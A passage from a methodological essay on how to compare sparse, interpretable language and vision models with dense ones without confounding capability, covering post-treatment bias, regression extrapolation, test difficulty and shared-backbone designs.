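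No dense model in this comparison matches the sparse one in both width and loss, but the project's public snapshots, saved after every tenth of training, might include one. A researcher could score the neurons of the wide dense model at the snapshot where its loss equals that of the finished sparse model, though that snapshot would have the drawbacks of any partly trained network.

Other researchers match models by size. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests descriptions of single weights on ten separate samples of text and counts a weight as interpretable only if its description holds up on average. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models pass, compared with 1% in a dense model of comparable size. Models of equal size may well differ in loss, so some of this difference could come from capability. But capability would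 have to change the share tenfold or more to explain all of it. The results of the two matches in *Sparse Transformer* differed by far less, although they used a different measure.

These results are good evidence that sparsity makes the parts of a small language model easier to describe, even at equal loss, but none of them measures how many bugs were found or repaired.

### Accuracy is a result of the architecture

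In these experiments, the treatment (what the experimenter varies) is the choice between a transparent and a dense architecture. Accuracy is a post-treatment variable, one that the treatment may have affected, because the architecture helps determine it. Comparing only models with equal accuracy can therefore introduce bias.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that several laboratories train both kinds of model. Half of the laboratories have clean data and half have messy data. Clean data raise accuracy by 10 points, while transparency lowers it by 10. Clean data also make bugs easier to explain, perhaps because each bug has a single cause. Transparency has no effect on debugging.

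| Invented figures | Accuracy | Debugging score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, messy data | 80% | 40% |
| Dense, clean data | 90% | 60% |
| Transparent, messy data | 70% | 40% |
| Transparent, clean data | 80% | 60% |

The average debugging score is 50% for both architectures, so a plain comparison correctly finds no effect. A researcher worried about the capability gap might compare only the models with 80% accuracy. She would then be comparing transparent models trained on clean data with dense models trained on messy data, and would find a 20-point advantage for transparency. If clean data instead removed the easy bugs and left the hard ones, the same procedure would make transparency look harmful.

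Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, give a formula for this bias. In a simple form, it is

matched difference = true effect + *γ* · (*u* in the transparent group − *u* in the dense group)

where *u* is the average level of an unmeasured factor among the selected models and *γ* is its effect on the score. Let *u* be 1 for clean data and 0 for messy data. Before matching, *u* averages 0.5 in both groups and the bias is zero. At 80% accuracy, it is 1 in the transparent group and 0 in the dense group. With *γ* equal to 20 points, the bias is 20 points. Since *u* could be anything that affects both accuracy and debugging, the bias can have any size and either sign.

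Montgomery and colleagues show how much this can matter in a real experiment. They asked 1,234 people online whether they would vote to keep a state supreme court judge, Allison Eid. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Because the group was chosen at random, comparing its answers with everyone else's gives the effect of the endorsement, which reduced support by 0.214 points on a four-point scale.

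Participants also placed themselves and the judge on a scale from liberal to conservative, and the researchers calculated the distance between the two. When they controlled for this distance, the estimated effect shrank to −0.057, which was not statistically significant. Among people who felt close to the judge, the effect became positive, at 0.257, and among the rest it was −0.460. The endorsement had made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were themselves more conservative than those who felt close to her without it. The researchers had created two different groups by selecting on a variable that the treatment had changed. For the same reason, −0.057 is not a clean estimate of the endorsement's direct effect. Montgomery and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 35 of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science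 journals.

The percentages used in many editing and debugging experiments have a similar flaw. Coppock (2019) discusses a study in which election officials received emails from people with Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were, but the name had already affected whether officials replied. If the least friendly officials ignored emails with Latino names, the remaining replies to those names would look friendlier than they should. An experimenter who tests each model on its own errors has the same problem, because the architecture affects which errors the model makes.

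When people are the subjects, researchers can often avoid the problem by measuring a variable earlier. Vanhove (2021), in *The consequences of controlling for a post-treatment variable*, considers a study of whether a teaching method improves conversation in French. A vocabulary test after the lessons may partly measure their effect, so controlling for it could do more harm than good. A test before the lessons would avoid this. A network has no useful accuracy before training, but the experimenter can fix or record other things in advance, such as the data, the budget, the random seed and the number of settings to try. In the example of the laboratories, comparing models trained on the same kind of data would show that transparency has no effect.

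Deliberate matching is safer than picking equally accurate pairs from a collection of finished models. If an experimenter trains both models on the same data with the same care and shrinks the dense one until the accuracies agree, data quality can't differ between them. But the comparison then varies size as well as architecture. It measures the direct effect of transparency only if size affects debugging solely through accuracy, which is doubtful because a bigger model has more parts to search.

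The usual advice in epidemiology is also against adjusting for what happens after the treatment, as Groenwold, Palmer and Tilling (2021) note in *To adjust or not to adjust*. But Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment*, concludes that in observational studies, where researchers don't assign the treatment, adjusting and not adjusting can both lead to bias, for different reasons. Adjustment may be advisable when a later measurement is a plausible stand-in for an earlier one that nobody made, such as test scores from the second year of high school in place of scores from before high school. It may also be advisable when the groups differ greatly in something that the treatment was not expected to change much.

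Both exceptions could apply to published language models. A company that releases a transparent model may have trained it on poorer data than its competitors used, without fully describing that data. Accuracy could then serve as a proxy for data quality, although it would also reflect the accuracy lost to transparency. If a model with a constraint as mild as a sparse decision layer were 15 points less accurate than a dense model, the gap would more likely come from some other difference between them.

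In either case, Rosenbaum recommends checking how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about the treatment's effect on the later variable. For example, the transparent model has 80% accuracy and a debugging score of 56%, while the dense model has 90% and 30%. If transparency caused the whole gap in accuracy, its total effect is 56 − 30 = 26 points. If poorer data caused the whole gap, the transparent model should be compared with a dense model at 80% accuracy, which scores 50%, so the effect is 6 points. If each caused half, the comparison should be with a dense model at 85%. Assuming that model scores about 40%, the effect is 16 points. The range from 6 to 26 points is wide, but every value is positive, so the researcher could at least conclude that transparency helps. This conclusion assumes that poorer data affect the debugging score only by lowering accuracy.

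### Correcting for accuracy after the experiment

Researchers who can't train new models often turn to regression. They collect a set of transparent and dense models and fit an equation such as

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁ · transparent + *b*₂ · accuracy

where "transparent" is 1 for a transparent model and 0 for a dense one. The number *b*₁ is then the estimated difference between the two kinds at equal accuracy. This has the same weakness as matching, because accuracy is still a post-treatment variable. The equation also allows only one value of *b*₁, whereas the direct effect in the earlier example was 6 points at one accuracy and 2 at another. Adding a term for transparency multiplied by accuracy would let it vary.

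A worse problem arises when the two groups' accuracies don't overlap. Suppose that the dense models have accuracies from 88% to 94%, the transparent ones from 70% to 80%, and the dense models' debugging score falls by 2 points for each point of accuracy. Extending this line, the regression predicts a score of 50% for a dense model with 80% accuracy. If a transparent model with that accuracy scores 56%, the estimated effect of transparency is 6 points. But the data include no dense models below 88%. If the line flattens out there and a dense model with 80% accuracy would score 40%, the effect is 16 points. If the line gets steeper and the model would score 60%, transparency makes debugging harder by 4 points. The data fit all three possibilities equally well, so the software may report a narrow margin of error even though the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the line below 88%.

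The best remedy is to train some weaker dense models to fill the capability gap. This should take little compute, since a weak dense model needs far less than a weight-sparse one of the same capability.

With several models of each kind, the experimenter can plot debugging score against accuracy and draw a curve for each family. The vertical distance between the curves at accuracy *a* is the matched difference. Readers can see where the families overlap, whether the curves cross, and how the difference changes with capability. If the plot also marks which models used the same training compute, readers can see the total effect too.

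Gao and colleagues plotted pretraining loss against circuit size for sparse models of different sizes. Nobody seems to have drawn similar curves for debugging scores. The public collection behind *Sparse Transformer* would be a convenient starting point, since it contains 28 sparse and 7 dense models with snapshots from throughout training. So far, only four of the finished models have published description scores.

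A curve still depends on how its models reached their accuracies, so varying width may give a different curve from varying training time, even for the same architecture. Drawing a curve for each method would show whether the transparent family stays ahead. Some researchers also keep only the best model at each level of loss. This favours the family with more attempts, because the best of 25 tries will usually beat the best of 10 even when the architectures are equally good. Plotting every run avoids this bias.

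### Equal scores on an easy test

Even a perfect match in accuracy can hide a capability gap if the accuracy test is too easy. Psychologists faced this problem when studying schizophrenia. Patients tended to do worse than other people on almost every task, and researchers wanted to know whether the patients had a particular difficulty with, say, abstract thought. Researchers often gave patients and healthy people two tests to see which one the patients fell further behind on.

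*Problems in the measurement of cognitive deficit* (Chapman and Chapman, 1973) argues that this comparison is often misleading. If two tests differ in reliability (how consistently they measure differences between people), the more reliable one will show a larger deficit in the less able group, even if the deficit is completely general. *This Week's Citation Classic* (Chapman and Chapman, 1984) explains that, other things being equal, tests with many questions of middling difficulty tend to show the largest deficits. A weaker group has little room to fall behind on a question that almost everyone gets right.

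A small accuracy gap on an easy test can become a much larger one on a harder test. Suppose a dense model gets 95% on an easy test, a transparent one gets 93%, and an experimenter accepts this as a match. The dense model's odds of being right are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and the transparent model's are 93 to 7, or about 13.3 to 1, so the dense model's odds are 1.43 times as good. If the same ratio holds on a harder test where the transparent model gets 50%, the dense model gets 59%. The gap grows from 2 points to 9 only because the questions are harder.

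Suppose the harder test measures whether an edited model gets the consequences of a new fact right. A small general weakness in the transparent model would make it do worse than the dense model on this test, even if the two were equally easy to edit and almost equally accurate before the edit. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that editing works worse in transparent models. Chapman and Chapman note that the same problem can arise in many other studies where accuracy varies between subjects or conditions. Strauss (2001), in *Demonstrating specific cognitive deficits*, repeats their warning that such results are ambiguous unless the tests are about equally good at revealing differences.

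Their solution is to match the tests before comparing the groups. The two tests should have similar reliability, spread of scores and range of question difficulty, judged by the performance of healthy people alone. For language models, an experimenter could first give the accuracy test and the debugging test to a series of dense models from weak to strong, and adjust the questions until the models' scores spread out about equally on both. She would test the transparent models only afterward, so that a real effect of transparency couldn't influence the choice of questions.

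Pretraining loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so it can reliably detect even a small difference between two models, but most of those tokens have nothing to do with the bug under study. Accuracy on the relevant task is more specific but may come from a few hundred questions, many of them too easy or too hard for both models. An experimenter can match the models on one measure and report the other. If the models have equal loss but differ by 10 points on questions similar to those in the debugging test, they are not equally capable in the way that matters for that test.

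## Does a shared backbone remove the confound?

An experimenter has less to match if the transparent and dense versions come from the same trained network, called the shared backbone. Both versions then have the same training data and have learned much of the same information.

Researchers have built such pairs in several ways. They can freeze a network's features and attach a dense and a sparse decision layer, so only the last layer differs. They can train a dense model further until it becomes transparent, so the transparent version starts from the dense model's weights, but any of them may change. They can also keep two separate networks and train translations between their internal signals, so a person can read one network and intervene in the other.

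### The same features with two decision layers

Wong and colleagues (2021) came closest to a direct test in their work on sparse decision layers. Their models, ResNet-50 and the language model BERT, are small by current standards, but they compared a dense and a sparse version of the same network and had people use both.

The penalty that drives most of the layer's weights to zero is the elastic net. For a single numerical output, the new weights *β* are the ones that minimise

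(1/2*N*) · Σ*ᵢ* (*yᵢ* − *β*₀ − *xᵢ* · *β*)² + *λ* · [*α* · Σ*ⱼ* |*βⱼ*| + ½(1 − *α*) · Σ*ⱼ* *βⱼ*²]

The first part measures how badly the layer fits *N* training examples, where *xᵢ* is the list of features for example *i* and *yᵢ* is the correct output. The second part is the penalty. Its absolute values add the same amount for every unit of weight, however small the weight is, so a feature that improves the fit by less than that amount per unit gets a weight of exactly zero. The squares add almost nothing near zero. They are included to keep features with nearly the same information together, since the absolute values alone might keep one and drop the rest. Classification uses the same penalty with a different measure of fit.

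The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. By lowering it step by step, Wong and colleagues obtained a series of layers, from one that uses no features to one that uses them all. They then took the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data was at most 5% below that of the best layer. These are some of the resulting test accuracies, in per cent:

| Task | Dense layer | Sparse layer | Difference |
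|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03 | 72.24 | −1.79 |
| Places-10 (ten kinds of scene) | 83.30 | 77.40 | −5.90 |
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 91.51 | 90.37 | −1.14 |
| Toxic comments | 83.33 | 82.47 | −0.86 |
| Insulting comments | 72.72 | 77.14 | +4.42 |

Sharing every feature doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. On Places-10, the error rate is 16.7% for the dense version and 22.6% for the sparse one, which is about a third more errors. The gap also depends on the 5% rule, since a weaker penalty would keep more features and lose less accuracy. The rule picks a layer by its accuracy, which sparsity affects, so it can reintroduce a little post-treatment bias.

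An inspector could keep the dense layer and look only at its largest weights. To test whether this would be enough, Wong and colleagues restricted each layer to its most heavily weighted features. With ten features per class on ImageNet, the sparse layer still reached 69.8%, close to its full accuracy, while the dense layer fell from 74.0% to 58.5%. With five features on film reviews, the sparse layer lost no accuracy, and the dense layer dropped to 53.1%, barely better than guessing. The dense layer relies on so many features that a short list of them gives a misleading picture of it.

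### What people could do with each version

In the largest human study, annotators saw five features that a decision layer used for an unnamed class, each with its weight and a synthetic picture of the pattern that activates it. They then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The answer counted as correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability for the class. Annotators were correct in 63.0% of cases with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, where guessing gives 33.3%.

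When the photograph with the highest probability showed something from another class, the annotators still found it 57.3% of the time with the sparse layer and 30.6% with the dense one, so they weren't simply recognising the object.

A capability gap can hardly explain a difference of 27 points. The network in this study was 61.2% accurate with its dense layer and 57.7% accurate with the sparse one, a gap of under 4 points. The score also isn't a percentage of the model's errors, so a different mix of easy and hard errors can't inflate it as it could in the earlier invented examples.

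The size of the difference depends on the five-feature limit. The sparse layer used about 39 features per class, so five are a fair sample. Wong and colleagues excluded features with very small weights from both layers, but five features still cover much less of the evidence in the dense layer, which used 2,048. With a better tool for summarising hundreds of features, people might do better than chance on the dense layer. The study also measures how well people can predict a model's behaviour, which may help with debugging but isn't the same as finding a bug.

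A second study comes closer to bug-finding. Wong and colleagues looked for features that a layer used for two classes. For each feature, they showed annotators three photographs from each class that strongly activated it. The annotators had to say whether the six photographs shared a pattern, describe it, and decide whether it belonged to the objects or to their surroundings. A pattern in the surroundings, such as water behind a snorkel, suggests a misleading cue.

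Annotators recognised a common pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. Both layers draw on the same features, so the difference must come from which features each layer uses. However, annotators placed a smaller share of the sparse layer's patterns in the surroundings, so they may have found more patterns without finding more misleading cues. If the sparse layer relies on fewer such cues, that could be an improvement, but the two versions would then have different bugs.

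The third comparison used film reviews and needed no annotators. For each feature, Wong and colleagues listed the words that activate it most and the words that suppress it most. They then took a sentence that the model classified as positive and chose a word in it that activated a feature the decision layer used. They replaced that word with a random one from the feature's suppressing list, so "A marvel like none you've seen" became "A failure like none you've seen". If the lists describe the model well, the swap should change the classification. It did so in 73.1% of cases with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one.

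The comparison used only sentences for which both layers had a possible swap, so sentences that suited just one layer can't explain the result. The accuracies differ by about one point. The 21-point advantage is therefore good evidence that a sparse layer makes it easier to predict what will change a model's answer.

The study in which annotators looked at misclassified pictures has no such comparison. For a picture *x* of class *l* that the sparse layer assigns to class *p*, Wong and colleagues calculated how much each feature favoured the wrong class over the right one:

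*γᵢ* = (*W*[*p*, *i*] − *W*[*l*, *i*]) · *fᵢ*(*x*)

Here *fᵢ*(*x*) is the value of feature *i* for the picture, and *W*[*p*, *i*] is the weight of that feature for class *p*. The feature with the highest *γ* is the "problematic" one, and annotators saw only pictures where setting it to zero corrected the error.

Annotators recognised the problematic feature's pattern in 70.7% of the pictures, compared with 16.6% for a feature chosen at random. The difference shows that they didn't just agree to everything. But annotators never saw the dense layer's problematic features, so we can't conclude from the 70.7% that sparsity made errors easier to explain. A single feature would probably decide fewer of the dense layer's errors, but where it did, annotators might recognise its pattern just as often, since both layers use the same features.

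### A bug in both versions

The best example of debugging in this work involves a classifier for toxic comments. Toxic-BERT treated the names of religions, nationalities and other groups as signs of toxicity, so its developers trained a second model, Debiased-BERT, to avoid this. Wong and colleagues gave both models sparse decision layers and read the word lists of the features those layers used.

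In the sparse version of Toxic-BERT, words for groups of people made up 27% of the words for the features that signalled toxicity. In the dense version, they made up only 7.5%, even among the ten most heavily weighted features. Both versions use the same network, which was already known to have the bug, so this is fairly clean evidence that the bug is easier to see through the sparse layer.

Debiased-BERT had a bug. Words for groups of people no longer counted as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words for features that counted against it. To test this, Wong and colleagues added "christianity" to the end of sentences that the sparse version had correctly called toxic. The sparse version then called 74.4% of them non-toxic.

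The dense version called 62.2% of the same altered sentences non-toxic, so it has the bug as well. The sparse version had called all of these sentences toxic before the word was added, but the dense version may have already called some of them non-toxic, so the figure isn't exactly a flip rate. There are probably few such sentences, because the dense version classifies 91.6% of comments correctly in a balanced test.

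Because the two versions share a backbone, an inspector who finds a bug in the readable, sparse version can check at once whether the dense version has it too, which is harder with two separate models. The check is necessary because the dense version sometimes doesn't have the bug. In another experiment, Wong and colleagues edited photographs to contain water or a chain-link fence. The edits reliably made the sparse version predict a snorkel or a baseball player, but they caused the same error in the dense version only in some cases.

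Invented numbers can illustrate why the results differ. Suppose water adds 3 points to the score for "snorkel" in both versions. In the sparse version, the true class leads by 2 points before the water is counted, so the water changes the answer. In the dense version, hundreds of small contributions give the true class a lead of 5 points, so the answer stays the same. Both versions use the misleading cue, but an experimenter who counts only changed answers would find the bug only in the sparse version.

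### Adding names to the features

The features in these experiments have no names, so the inspector has to guess their meaning from pictures or word lists. A post-hoc concept bottleneck tries to fix this without retraining the network. For each concept on a list, such as "striped", researchers find a direction in the frozen network's feature space that separates examples with the concept from examples without it. The concept's score for a new picture is the projection of its features onto that direction:

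*sᵢ*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) · *cᵢ* / ‖*cᵢ*‖²

where *f*(*x*) is the list of features and *cᵢ* is the direction for concept *i*. A sparse decision layer then uses these scores instead of the original features. Later versions ask a language model to suggest the concepts, so that nobody has to write the list or label examples by hand.

This comparison shares less than the one between two decision layers, even though both keep the network frozen. In that one, the sparse decision layer could choose from all 2,048 features. Here, as in other concept bottlenecks, the capability gap can return unless researchers add an unlabelled side channel. The concept names can also be wrong. If most of the striped examples are zebras, the "striped" direction may partly detect grass, and an inspector who trusts the label will overlook the error.

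### Training a dense model until it becomes sparse

A more thorough conversion changes the inside of the network. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* does this for attention. In an ordinary model, each attention head lets every token read a little from every earlier token. The method puts a gate on each of these connections, or edges. The gate is open with a probability that depends on the two tokens, and a closed gate lets nothing through. Training then looks for the weights that

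minimise Σ*ₗ* E[open edges in layer *l*], subject to loss ≤ *τ*

The sum runs over all layers, E is the average over the random gates, and *τ* is the target loss. An automatic control strengthens the push for fewer edges while the loss is below the target and weakens it when the loss rises above the target. The design is unusual because matching the two models is part of the training.

| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Attention edges left |
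|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. The targets are slightly above the original losses, so a small capability gap remains by design. At the rate Madsen and colleagues found for their dense models, the original losses correspond to about 10% more compute for GPT-2 and 34% more for OLMo-7B. These differences are far smaller than the extra compute weight-sparse transformers need.

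Two details of the training help keep the versions comparable. An extra term in the objective rewards the sparse model for matching the original's probabilities, so it should preserve many of the original's errors as well as its average loss. And in a preliminary experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers trained a dense and a sparse version further on the same text, which separates the effect of sparsity from that of the extra training. The two versions then did about equally well on two tests of finding information in a long passage (91.8% and 91.9% on one, 92.5% and 92.2% on the other).

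The sparse models have much smaller circuits. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, 9 attention heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right letter in the sparse version, compared with 61 in the dense one. Across tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. These figures measure circuit size, and the experiments didn't test whether anyone could find a bug more easily.

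*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* also shows that the conversion changes how the model works. The researchers ranked GPT-2's attention heads by their importance for two tasks, before and after post-training. Only about 40–50% of the top heads were the same, though such percentages depend on how overlap is measured. For single edges, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads paired at random. The paper treats this as expected, since the aim is to move the computation into simpler pathways, not preserve the old ones.

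The new pathways are the right thing to read if the inspector wants to know why the converted model makes an error, but they may not explain the original model's errors. Like the moderately pruned networks that Liebenwein and colleagues tested, a converted model probably stays close to its parent and inherits many of its bugs, but it can give the same wrong answer for a different reason.

Image classifiers allow a similar conversion, called B-cosification. An ordinary neuron computes a weighted sum *w* · *x* of its inputs. A B-cos neuron multiplies this sum by a factor that depends on the angle between the inputs and the weights:

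|cos(*x*, *w*)|^(*B* − 1) · (*w* · *x*)

With *B* = 1, the factor is 1 and the neuron is an ordinary one, so researchers can start from the weights of a trained network. They then raise *B*, usually to 2, and train further. A higher *B* makes the neuron respond weakly unless the inputs line up with its weights, which encourages the weights to resemble meaningful patterns. For any one picture, the whole network amounts to a single weighted sum of the pixels, and researchers can display the weights in that sum as a coloured image. The image shows which parts of the picture counted towards a class, but not what the individual neurons do. As with sparse attention, the extra training can change the accuracy and the bugs.

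### Rewriting the weights

A conversion can stay closer to the original if it doesn't train the network at all. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix *W* with the product of two sparse ones:

*W* ≈ *A* · *B*

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. If *h* is the incoming signal, unit *i* computes *zᵢ* = *h* · *Aᵢ* and adds *zᵢBᵢ* to the result, so a researcher can switch it off without changing the others. The method allows a fixed number of nonzero entries and searches for the *A* and *B* that minimize the average error, ‖*hW* − *hAB*‖², on signals from a small sample of text.

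Yan and colleagues needed a few thousand tokens of text to bring the loss close to the original model's for one matrix in GPT-2, while methods that train a replacement needed about a million. They then compared circuits only between replacements whose losses differed by at most 0.001. At equal performance on four tasks, the circuits from their method had markedly fewer edges. They found the same pattern in newer models, including in one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B.

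A tolerance of 0.001 is very strict, but it applies to an average. If a replacement's loss rose by 1 on one token in a thousand and stayed the same on the others, the average would rise by 0.001. On that one token, the probability of the right word could fall from 0.90 to 0.33. A bug that affects one token in a thousand could therefore appear or disappear while the models still count as matched. Yan and colleagues warn that matched loss can't guarantee agreement with the original on every input.

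A control experiment removes the gap completely by splitting the GPT-2 matrix *W* into two dense factors whose product is exactly *W*. The rewritten model computes the same function as the original, so it has the same bugs. But its circuits needed more edges than those of the sparse version, because each unit connects to almost every input and output. In this case, at least, getting more readable circuits required accepting some approximation error.

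The errors add up when researchers rewrite a whole model. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights and a loss of 3.90. They then trained the remaining weights further without adding connections, which lowered the loss to 3.44. A weight-sparse model that they trained from scratch, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. Training it took 2.9 billion tokens, while the conversion took 21 million, not counting the text OpenAI had used to train GPT-2.

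### One editing test on a single model

Yan and colleagues also ran a small editing test with no possible capability gap, because every method edited the same dense matrix in GPT-2. The prompt was "The opposite of up is", and the aim was to raise the score of "down" relative to "left". One edit used a unit from the sparse decomposition to determine which incoming signals would trigger the change. They compared this edit with one based on a random unit, with LoRA, and with a dense edit that used the model's own signal for this prompt.

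At the strongest setting, the edit based on the chosen unit raised the score difference by 0.216, which multiplies the odds of "down" over "left" by about 1.24. It barely affected the model's predictions on seven unrelated prompts. For a similar gain, it did less damage than LoRA or the edit based on a random unit, but the dense edit did best.

This design tests whether a readable decomposition helps someone edit a dense model, which is a narrower question than how two architectures compare. All the methods start from the same model, so the scores need no correction for headroom. The decomposition helped compared with some methods but wasn't necessary, since a direct edit that never used the sparse units had the better trade-off. A single prompt can't settle the matter, and this one didn't test bug repair, because the model could already give the opposite of "up".

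### Translating between two networks

Gao and colleagues tried a looser connection. They trained a weight-sparse transformer alongside an existing dense one and added "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal signals. Every attention and feed-forward layer has a bridge before it. Each bridge has an encoder, from dense to sparse, and a decoder, from sparse to dense.

The training has three aims besides ordinary next-token prediction. Each translation should closely match the signal in the other network. The predictions should match the dense network's own when the dense network processes the first few layers and the sparse one processes the rest. The same should hold when the sparse network begins and the dense one finishes. A 4-layer transformer has 4 attention and 4 feed-forward layers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways of assigning these 8 layers to the two networks. The training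 covers only the assignments with a single switch between networks, which Gao and colleagues describe as an approximation to covering them all.

They used the bridges to carry an intervention from the sparse network to the dense one. In the sparse network, they found a signal that records whether a Python string began with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave the networks a string that began with a double mark, calculated how the signal would differ for a single one, and sent that difference across the bridge. The dense network became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second intervention made it more likely to print a colon after `return True`, as if the line had begun with `while`, but the effect was weaker.

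Bridges allow an experiment in which the sparse network's capability matters less, although they don't make the two networks equally capable, and Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. One group of inspectors could look for a bug in a dense model with ordinary tools, while another looked for the same bug with those tools and a sparse network connected to the model by bridges. The experimenter would judge both groups' repairs on the dense model. The result would show the value of a transparent companion to a dense model, but not the value of a transparent model used by itself.

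The sparse network's weakness could still confound the comparison. If the network is too small to learn the skill in which the bug occurs, it has no signal for the bridge to translate. Gao and colleagues suggest training such a network only on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception, which might leave it enough capacity to learn that behaviour.

### Bugs in the part nobody can read

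All of these designs make only part of the model readable. A sparse decision layer shows which features the network uses, but not how it computes them. Sparse attention shows where information goes, but the feed-forward layers remain dense. If the bug is in the dense part, both versions have it, and someone inspecting the transparent version may have no advantage.

Suppose a network has a feature that responds as strongly to an empty sky as to a bird in front of one. An inspector sees from the sparse decision layer that the class "bird" relies on this feature. She looks at the pictures that activate it most, sees birds in front of skies, and concludes that it detects birds. To address this problem, Wong and colleagues showed annotators pictures from two classes instead of one, which makes it easier to tell the object from its background. Even an inspector who finds the bug can't repair it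 in the decision layer if no other feature detects birds independently of the sky.

Making the features more readable brings back a capability gap. Wong and colleagues note that pictures of what activates a feature are often hard to interpret in ordinary networks. For their studies of prediction and misclassification, they therefore used a network with adversarial training, which means it was trained on pictures with small changes designed to fool it. This tends to produce more recognisable features, but with a dense decision layer, that network scored 61.2% accuracy on ImageNet, 13 percentage points below the ordinary one.

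The comparison between its two decision layers is still fair, because both use the weaker network. But the 27-point advantage in predicting the model may not be as large with features that are harder to recognise, because a short list of pictures may be little better than a long one if annotators can't make sense of them.

### Converted models and models built to be transparent

A good result for a converted model may also be weak evidence about models that are transparent from the start. A converted model inherits what its dense parent learned without constraints, including skills that a sparse model might never learn on its own. Its advantage in debugging could be larger or smaller than that of a weight-sparse transformer or a model such as Steerling-8B.

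The two sparse versions of GPT-2 that Yan and colleagues compared give some evidence of a difference, although they had the same number of nonzero weights and almost the same loss. On two of four tasks, their circuits were about equally good. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch did practically no harm and sometimes helped. One of these tasks was to work out who receives an object in a sentence such as "Mary gave a ball to". In the converted model, removing the circuit made performance worse on all four tasks, as expected if the model relies on the circuit. The model trained from scratch may never have properly learned the two tasks where removal did little harm, which would be a capability gap despite the similar loss. It may instead spread the computation over more parts than the search for circuits could find.

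*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* leaves open whether a model trained to be sparse from the start would develop different or simpler circuits. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models share many basic mechanisms. If they do, lessons from one should often apply to the other, but so far the evidence for this comes mostly from small models and simple tasks.

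A shared backbone is therefore best suited to testing the narrow question of whether a sparse last layer affects how well people debug. If the features are frozen and the decision layers are nearly equal in accuracy, researchers can attribute a difference in people's performance to the last layer's sparsity with some confidence. As a conversion makes more of the network readable, it can change the mechanisms and the bugs more, and the comparison becomes more like one between two separately trained models.

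## Can both models be tested on the same bug?

When two models come from separate training runs, an experimenter can equalise the test instead of the models. She can use only inputs that both models get wrong, or that both get right. She can plant the same bug in both models. Or she can show all participants the same predictions and vary only how much of the model they see.

### Inputs that both models get wrong

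Testing both models only on the errors they share removes any difference in the mix of errors. In the invented editing example with 1,000 facts, both models scored 40% on the 250 facts that both originally got wrong, so the transparent model's false advantage disappeared.

Yes. A trained model keeps no memory of a test, so an experimenter can run both models on every input and see exactly which errors they share. Experimenters can't easily do this with people. In the email study that Coppock discusses, a fair comparison of friendliness would cover only officials who would have replied whichever name was on the email. But each official can receive the email for the first time only once, so the experimenter can't see how the same official would have responded to each name.

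The drawback is that shared errors are unrepresentative. The 250 facts make up 83% of the dense model's 300 errors but only half of the transparent model's 500. The other half are facts that the dense model learned on its own, which the example assumed are easier to insert. Suppose transparency helps only with these easier facts, raising the success rate from 80% to 95%. Both models would still score 40% on the shared set, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that transparency makes no difference to editing.

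Faulty test questions are probably also overrepresented among shared errors. Suppose the official answer is wrong for 20 of 1,000 inputs, and both models give the true answer each time. The test marks all 20 as errors for both models. If the dense model has 100 errors and the transparent model has 200, those 20 make up a fifth of the first set and a tenth of the second. If the models share 60 errors, the same 20 make up a third of the shared set. An inspector who looks for a bug behind those 20 answers will find none, however readable the model is, because the answers are correct.

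Checking the labels by hand would remove the faulty questions but not the bias towards hard ones. An experimenter could also train several networks of each kind and keep the questions that most of them get wrong. The set would then depend less on chance differences between training runs, but its questions would be even harder.

Even when the two models fail on the same input, they may have different bugs, especially if their wrong answers differ. Requiring the same wrong answer makes a common cause more likely but leaves fewer inputs to test.

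### Inputs that both models get right

Correct answers are useful for other tests. For example, an experimenter can overwrite the 450 facts that both models know, or ask inspectors whether a model is right for the wrong reasons.

The closest recent comparison, Sheng and Fu's *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), concerns circuits. Sheng and Fu trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to write steps of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. For instance, given proofs of *p* and *q*, the model might have to prove "(*p* and *q*) or *r*". It has no proof of *r*, so it has to choose the left side and combine the proofs of *p* and *q*.

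In one study, researchers trained dense models and sparse models with 25% to 90% of their weights held at zero. On this narrow task, the sparse models did no worse than the dense ones. After reinforcement learning, the dense models averaged about 94% on two sets of test problems, and the models with 75% sparsity averaged between 96% and 97%. These models are much less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues.

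Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from one dense and one 75%-sparse model and compared them on prompts that both models solved. This gave 16 matched cases, each covering one task and one type of circuit. They also used 16 near misses, taken from the unsuccessful cases that came closest to the correct answer.

One comparison used the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit and measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of ten share eight heads, they contain 12 different heads, and the index is 8/12, or 0.67. Another comparison grouped individual connections by layer, component type and role, and used the ten highest-scoring groups from each circuit.

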